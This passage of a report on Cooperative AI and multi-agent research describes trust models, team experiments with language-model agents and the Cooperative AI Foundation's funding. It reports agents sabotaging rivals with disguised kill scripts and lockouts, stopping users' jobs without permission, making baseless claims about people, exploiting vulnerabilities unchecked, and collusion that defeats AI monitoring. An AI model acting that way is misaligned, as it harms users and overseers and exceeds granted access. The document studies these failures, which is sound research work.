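A stranger therefore starts at 0.5. A partner that has kept three deals and broken one scores 4/6, or 0.67. Four deals are not much evidence, so TRAVOS also calculates how likely it is that the partner's true reliability lies close to the score. Here, the probability that it lies within 0.2 of the score is about 0.72. If the agent requires a probability of 0.95, it asks others about their experience with the partner.

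Suppose a witness reports 18 kept deals and 2 broken ones. Adding these to the agent's own count would raise the score to 22/26, or 0.85. But the witness may be lying, perhaps to help a friend. TRAVOS estimates the probability that the report is accurate from the witness's earlier similar reports and how the partners in question then behaved. If that probability is 0.5, TRAVOS moves the report's average and uncertainty halfway back towards the values for complete ignorance. The 20 reported deals then count as about 2.9 kept and 0.8 broken, and the score rises to only 0.71.

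The formula gives old and new deals the same weight, which a patient swindler can exploit. A partner that keeps 100 promises and then breaks a very large one still scores 101/103, or 0.98. Dafoe and colleagues cite TRAVOS among systems that reveal whether agents have kept past agreements, and they treat a good reputation as collateral that an agent would lose by cheating. The partner in this example loses very little of its reputation. Reputation was also the weakest of the devices in CoopEval, the test of language models described earlier.

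### Language models with conflicting goals

Experiments in 2026 put groups of language-model agents into situations much closer to ordinary work. One experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) resembles a three-player game of Chicken. According to an extract in skybrian-links' *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, the idea came from behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same Python program on a shared machine, each in a different language. Only one version could run at a time, and at first no copy knew about the others.

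新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！Anthropic：一个AI安全，一群AI未必* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes how the agents assumed sabotage when their work disappeared. They wrote scripts to kill their rivals' programs, disguised the scripts with harmless names and took away each other's access to the machine. One agent followed the logic of the game of Chicken, reasoning that locking out the others was aggressive but that otherwise all three would keep overwriting each other's work forever.

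Anthropic ran each model 120 times. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, in which the agents deleted their hostile code, apologised and asked a human to decide. This is a much better outcome than we would expect from the payoffs alone, but the agents reached it after they had started attacking each other, and in some runs after one had already locked the others out.

Conflicts are usually milder when people's agents share a resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team in which each user has their own agent with a single coordinator that serves everyone, using 77 scenarios and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one environment, researchers share a computing budget; in another, programmers need to merge their changes before a deadline; and in a third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives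 the results for two models when the team's agents could talk to each other. For the clinic, it shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
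| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants placed group orders and bookings. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The computing budget looks like a social dilemma because every user wants more of it than there is, but Paliskara and colleagues didn't measure what an agent would gain by defecting. Much of the failure was inaction. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. This is similar to firing the beam in Gathering, except that the group usually did better in the runs where it happened. A rule that labels every such act as defection would misclassify these cases, although users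 whose jobs were stopped might well consider it defection.

More communication didn't always help. Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without private messages (81%, compared with about 70% in matching runs), probably because they could still read shared patient notes. In group orders, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in about a third to half of the runs that agent acted before reading it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs. Simply trying again rescued 46%, and letting only a lead agent place the order rescued 47%. With the computing budget, a lead that ranked jobs by value did make teams of four and eight do better than the coordinator. What helped depended on whether the team lacked priorities or had failed to read its messages.

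### Language models with a common goal

Teams can fail even when nobody's interests conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because meeting the 95% target meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

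In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who couldn't talk to each other. The team's program caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview and about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. As in Gathering and Wolfpack, greater capability worsened the outcome in one task but not the other.

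Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for someone else to solve. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. The next table shows each arrangement's gain over the basic team in the percentage of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points averaged over the models, and how much of that gain these three behaviours account for.

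| Arrangement | Gain | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. The group chat's gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either. Results with a lead alone varied across models, so combining a lead with a document was the safest choice. The document seems to work differently, by making each programmer more cautious.

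The statistical analysis can't prove that the three behaviours caused the gap. The safety lead provides stronger evidence, because it changed who was responsible and the gap mostly closed. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. All the models also came from the same company.

### Agents that think alike

Classic models of trust and norms deal with problems that arise because agents differ, but copies of one language model have problems because they are alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning kept avoiding a road even though it was emptier. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average journeys of under an hour, but none of the agents did. People's habits varied, which may have helped spread them between the roads.

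Giving agents different information can reduce waste. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services able to complete eight requests. The groups wasted less capacity when each member received a different random number than when all received the same one. The two bargainers dividing nine hours had to randomise for a similar reason.

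Agents that communicate can also divide up work by themselves. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the study, reports that they found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison favors the group because it used about four times as much computation and looked in places that the separate agents were not told to search. Within the same parts of the code, both approaches used about the same amount of computation per flaw. But only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so coordination led the agents to find different flaws.

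Agents can also use the same skill in an attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses Anthropic's search alongside an incident in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had posted on a message board. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. The 2020 paper warned about this kind of harm to outsiders, and the incident shows why a norm of helping teammates isn't enough.

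### Is agent theory being ignored?

Some agent researchers complain that the people building language-model agents ignore decades of relevant theory. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), by Emanuele La Malfa, Michael Wooldridge and colleagues, argues that much of the new work uses the vocabulary of multi-agent systems without the principles behind it. It criticises how this work handles agents' social abilities, environment design, coordination and communication, and the measurement of group behaviour. Researchers risk spending years on problems that others have already solved. In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum argue more constructively that the agent community's explicit models of goals, communication and institutions could make language-model agents more transparent and accountable.

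The two team studies partly support the complaint. Srinivasan and colleagues and Paliskara and colleagues each give the older field one sentence and cite mainly textbooks and a survey. However, Srinivasan and colleagues also cite the 2020 paper and an AAMAS paper on formal contracts, and Paliskara and colleagues cite CoopEval. The Cooperative AI agenda seems to be one way agent research still reaches people who work on language models.

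The older models assumed fixed goals and formal messages. Normative system games require every goal to be written as a logical formula, and the trust model TRAVOS requires every deal to be recorded as either kept or broken. A language-model agent gets its task in ordinary words and may interpret it in unexpected ways. In the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often offered urgent patients a waiting list or self-care advice instead of an appointment. In the group orders, 58% of Opus 5 team runs included a claim about a person that the agent had no basis for. A payoff table would not have predicted either behaviour. The most effective remedy in the clinic was a set of plain instructions, which raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%.

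Yet several of the remedies would be familiar to an agent researcher: a role with authority, a written set of rules, and a check that blocks an action until the agent has met a condition. Javier Vázquez-Salceda and the Dignums wrote about organising agents in the AAMAS journal in 2005, and Dafoe and colleagues cite them for the idea that norms can organise agents. The concepts therefore carry over better than the formal models. CoopEval is the main exception, since its contracts and mediators came directly from game theory and worked well. But CoopEval told every model to maximise its own points, which gave the agents the kind of fixed goal that the older theory assumes.

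## The people, money and meetings that link agent research to AI safety

Leading agent researchers took part in Cooperative AI from its first public event, the 2020 workshop. Sarit Kraus, Vincent Conitzer and Kate Larson were among its nine organisers. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin spoke about agents that must work with teammates they have never met, and Kraus spoke about agents that work with people. The schedule published by Graepel and colleagues also lists a panel moderated by Larson, with Jeffrey Rosenschein, Michael Wooldridge and Natasha Jaques, a machine learning researcher then at Google.

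### Regulars and occasional authors

Board seats and prizes distinguish a conference's regulars from people who publish there occasionally. IFAAMAS board members serve six-year terms, and the agent community gives a yearly award to a researcher whose current work influences the field. The table lists the past and present board members named by IFAAMAS and the award winners listed in IFAAMAS's *ACM SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award*.

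| Researcher | Award | On the board list | Part in Cooperative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Wooldridge | 2006 | yes | 2020 panel |
| Sarit Kraus | 2007 | yes | 2020 organiser and speaker |
| Joseph Halpern | 2011 | no | CAIF grant |
| Jeffrey Rosenschein | 2013 | yes | 2020 panel |
| Michael Wellman | 2014 | yes | CAIF grant |
| Peter Stone | 2016 | yes | 2020 speaker |
| David Parkes | 2017 | yes | CAIF grant |
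| Vincent Conitzer | 2021 | yes | 2020 organiser, CAIF grant, adviser |
| Kate Larson | – | yes | Co-author of the 2020 paper, organiser, adviser |

Conitzer has also been program chair of AAMAS. In 2022, IFAAMAS gave its influential paper award to Conitzer and Sandholm's work on the best strategy to commit to. IFAAMAS gave the same award to *Rules of Encounter* in 2026, noting that much of the earlier research had assumed that agents shared a goal.

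The DeepMind researchers are less closely tied to the conference. Thore Graepel and Joel Leibo co-wrote the AAMAS study of sequential social dilemmas. Jakob Foerster, now at Oxford, presented a method called LOLA there in 2018, in which an agent takes into account how its moves will change what the other agent learns. None of the three has won the award. Yoram Bachrach, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, still publishes at the conference. Robohub's *Congratulations to the #AAMAS2025 best paper, best demo, and distinguished dissertation award* (2025) lists Bachrach and Larson among the ten people who wrote that year's best paper, on ranking AI agents.

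AAMAS regulars advise CAIF but don't govern it. The foundation's first web page named five prospective trustees: Allan Dafoe, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly. The foundation now lists Dafoe, Hadfield, Graepel, Jesse Clifton, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, as trustees. Hadfield chairs the board. Graepel, who joined in October 2025, is the trustee with the clearest record in agent research. Clifton works for Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's original funder. Larson and Conitzer are two of the seven advisers, alongside Leibo, Foerster, Jaques, Edward Hughes, and Noam Brown.

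Larson's course slides, *Cooperative AI* (2025), include a project that produced one paper for the Cooperative AI workshop in 2021 and another for AAMAS in 2023. Atrisha Sarkar, Larson and Krzysztof Czarnecki wanted a driverless car to cope with the variety of human drivers. Their model includes drivers who follow fixed rules without thinking about others, and drivers who reason about what others will do. Some of the second group will accept any sensible manoeuvre that keeps them above a personal threshold of safety. The car plans a response that works with a mixture of these drivers. In tests on recorded traffic and simulated critical situations, the models matched human driving well compared with earlier ones, and the car's plans worked with drivers of different risk tolerance.

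The slides also present older AAMAS work as research on institutions. One example is Larson and Greg d'Eon's 2020 study of how people divide a group's reward. Most participants gave equal shares to members who contributed equally. The Shapley value, a standard formula for fair division, also gives nothing to a member who contributed nothing, but even in the best case only 14 of 74 participants did this. In such cases, "cooperative AI" is a new label for work that agent researchers were already doing.

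### How AI safety came to multi-agent questions

Some AI safety researchers had reached similar questions before the 2020 paper. Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict, also from 2020, asks how powerful AI systems that act for different people might end up threatening or fighting each other. It takes the games of Leibo and colleagues as examples and sketches a general scheme for cooperating in them:

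1. The agents, or the people overseeing them, agree on a measure of joint welfare, such as the product of both sides' gains.
2. Each agent adopts the policy that maximises this measure.
3. Each agent watches for signs of defection, such as rewards lower than cooperation should bring.
4. An agent that detects defection switches to a policy that punishes the other.

If two agents can observe each other's defections with certainty, the threat of permanent punishment is enough to keep them cooperating. Clifton still considers this threat very dangerous, because when observation is imperfect, one false alarm would end cooperation for good. He suggests more forgiving punishments.

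At the 2021 workshop, Clifton, Dafoe and four co-authors presented a paper on what they call normative disagreement, where several cooperative deals are possible and each agent considers a different one fair. Learning methods that cooperate in simple dilemmas can fail in this situation. Rosenschein and Zlotkin worked on the same bargaining problem, but with fixed protocols instead of learning agents.

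In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger classified problems by how many people delegate tasks and how many AI systems carry them out. Most alignment research dealt with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger argued that solving this case would leave many of the dangers, because the world will have many people with many systems. Dafoe and colleagues made a similar point by distinguishing vertical from horizontal problems.

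*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which CAIF published in February 2025, brought the two groups together. Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, led the report, and its many co-authors include Conitzer, Larson, Parkes and Wellman as well as Clifton, Foerster and Leibo. They describe three types of failure:

- **Miscoordination:** agents want the same outcome but fail to reach it, like two driverless cars that each wait for the other to go.
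- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with a result that is worse than a deal they could have made.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they shouldn't, like pricing programs that keep prices high at customers' expense.

Agent researchers had studied the first two for decades. Collusion, a risk that Dafoe and colleagues had acknowledged, also matters for AI safety because methods that use one AI system to monitor another fail if the two work together. The report recommends that researchers test systems in groups as well as alone, develop incentives and secure protocols for agents that interact, and work with other disciplines. Agent researchers can build on existing theory for the protocols, but they have less experience testing large language models.

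### How CAIF chooses what to fund

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) asks whether possible research is likely to make an important contribution to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, whether someone would do it anyway, and whether the area lends itself to progress. The second criterion can rule out work that academics value highly, because a problem that several groups are racing to solve will probably be solved without CAIF's money.

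CAIF also looks for "differential progress", which means advancing faster on skills that reliably raise welfare than on skills that are equally useful for harm. Understanding others, for instance, also helps an agent deceive them. Research on such a skill could pass the three tests and still be a poor choice for a grant.

The Cooperative AI Foundation had listed twelve grants by December 2024. These are the ones closest to agent research:

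| Recipients | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | $500,000 | Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman | $347,424 | Measuring cooperation among competing AI systems |
| Ariel Procaccia | $233,264 | Combining many people's preferences into one policy |
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt | £166,370 | A postdoctoral post in a new multi-agent learning lab |
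| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes | $140,000 | Commitments that lead others to cooperate |
| Joseph Halpern | $123,682 | Defining intentions, including shared ones |

Conitzer, Wellman, Parkes and Halpern have all won the agent community's research award. Their four grants total about $1.1 million, 41% of the $2.7 million that CAIF awarded in dollars. Including three smaller grants in pounds and euros lowers the share to a little over a third. These grants tie CAIF to the agent community much more closely than the 8% of references in the 2020 paper suggests. However, a grant to a prominent agent researcher may not fund the kind of work AAMAS publishes.

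Two of the projects extend older theory towards cooperation. In the leader's game described earlier, the leader's best commitment took half a point from the follower. Gerstgrasser and Parkes study leaders whose commitments are meant to promote cooperation among others, and the leader can be the game's designer. Procaccia's project tests voting and the product of people's utilities as ways of choosing a policy for a group. The Zeuthen strategy maximises the same product for two bargainers. Here the product helps align one AI system with many people who disagree.

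Other large grants went to researchers outside the agent community's core. Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford received $500,000 to study how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. Jaques and Sergey Levine received $450,000 for work on negotiation by language models.

CAIF's PhD fellowships reach a younger group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) names 14 fellows chosen from 240 applications, up from 177 applications the year before. Foerster supervises two of them, and Procaccia co-supervises another. The top-ranked fellows can receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. Several projects are plainly about safety. One fellow is looking for the internal mechanisms that let models coordinate in secret, and another plans to plant decoy agents in a research team to detect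 collusion.

### The $10 million fund

In June 2026, CAIF joined Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, in offering up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. Schmidt Sciences manages the fund, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports it. The sum is roughly three times the total of CAIF's twelve listed grants.

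The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* covers only work on large ecosystems of agents deployed by different actors. Applicants could request either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to two years. The call draws on the 2025 risk report and lists among its forerunners Clifton's agenda, ARCHES and a 1995 article by the agent researchers Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. The funders expected to notify applicants in autumn 2026, but the foundation's website still had no mention of awards on 5 December, so it is unknown how much of the money will go to the agent community.

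### Meetings

CAIF's funding has reached the agent community more visibly than its events have. The foundation said it intended to hold workshops at major conferences, including AAMAS, IJCAI, AAAI and NeurIPS. But the first two Cooperative AI workshops took place at NeurIPS, as did contests in 2023 and 2024.

Public records show no CAIF workshop at AAMAS. AAMAS's *Workshops* (2026) describes 17 events, none organised under CAIF's name or devoted to Cooperative AI as such. CAIF's blog has posts on summer schools, retreats and contests, but no title up to September 2026 mentions AAMAS. DeepMind and Google sponsored the 2023 conference, but the University of Southampton's *Sponsors & Supporters* does not list CAIF. These records could miss a small workshop or tutorial in another year, but AAMAS has clearly not been one of the foundation's main venues.

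Agent researchers have more often gone to CAIF's events. CAIF's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021) lists talks by Bo An and Procaccia and a panel with Dafoe, Christopher Amato and Fei Fang. An, Amato and Fang all appear on the IFAAMAS board list and helped run AAMAS in 2026, Amato as program co-chair. Conitzer spoke in CAIF's online seminars in January 2022 on why AI agents may cooperate better if they don't resemble humans, and Fernando Santos of the IFAAMAS board spoke there in July 2026 on reputation.

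CAIF's own retreats bring in people who rarely attend technical conferences. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) reports on one in California that brought together researchers in AI, ethics and governance. One of their ideas was an AI mediator for negotiators who can't risk being seen offering a compromise. Each side would secretly tell the mediator what it could accept. If the positions overlapped, the mediator would propose a deal. If not, it would erase both positions. Neither side would have to concede first, but either could still lie to the mediator, as in the older bargaining procedures.

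Cooperative AI appeared by name on the AAMAS programme in 2025. IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2025) announced a panel on the subject, as well as keynotes by Rosenschein and Virginia Dignum. On the first day, Conitzer and three colleagues ran a workshop, *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2025*, on using voting theory to decide how AI systems should behave when people disagree.

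Safety had a modest place at AAMAS in 2026. At least two of the 50 parallel sessions in the conference's *Overview Program* had alignment or safety in their titles ("AI Alignment, Fairness & Ethics" and "Safe & Constrained RL"). The Rebellion and Disobedience in AI workshop was about when a machine should refuse an order, for example to prevent harm. Safety researchers tend to worry more about machines that resist correction, so agent and safety researchers have good reason to discuss when refusal is acceptable.

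Agent researchers are taking up language models in large numbers. IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) reports that the conference's new area for generative and agentic AI received 191 submissions in its first year. The area closest to the Cooperative AI agenda, which covers coordination, institutions, norms and ethics, did not grow. It received 53 submissions, compared with 54 the year before.

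### Was the field neglected?

Google Scholar indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone, and the agent community's work adds to that total. It is therefore hard to argue that research on interacting agents was neglected when CAIF began.

But the count includes agents trained to beat each other and teams that share a single reward. Larson notes in her slides that the best-known multi-agent successes, such as chess, Go and poker, are mostly in games of conflict, and argues that cooperation is unlikely to come as a by-product of other AI research. The two team studies described earlier partly support this, since more capable models did not reliably make better teams.

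CAIF's own test is whether a piece of work would happen without its support. The case that its support makes a difference is strongest for shared tools and contests, which a single lab has little reason to pay for. In 2023, CAIF spent $134,175 on a contest in which learning agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and 117 teams sent in 672 entries. The case is weaker for well-known professors, who can often find other funding, although a grant may still change what they work on or how soon. A proper test would compare what happened to the projects CAIF funded with what happened to those it turned down.

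Dafoe and colleagues argued for a new field because conversations between disciplines were missing, and thousands of papers within one discipline don't weaken that argument. The 2025 risk report is good evidence that some of these conversations now take place, but they still depend heavily on a few people, especially Conitzer and Larson, who hold positions on both sides. A regular CAIF workshop at AAMAS would have been an easy way to involve more of the agent community.

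The field is also less neglected than it was. When Google DeepMind helps pay for multi-agent safety research, any given project is more likely to happen without CAIF. The 2026 call acknowledges that market forces will solve some of the problems. A company that runs its own team of agents has a strong reason to make them work well together. It has less reason to pay for research on how its agents behave toward other companies' agents, because much of the benefit would go to others. The argument that the field is neglected remains most convincing for this kind of research.
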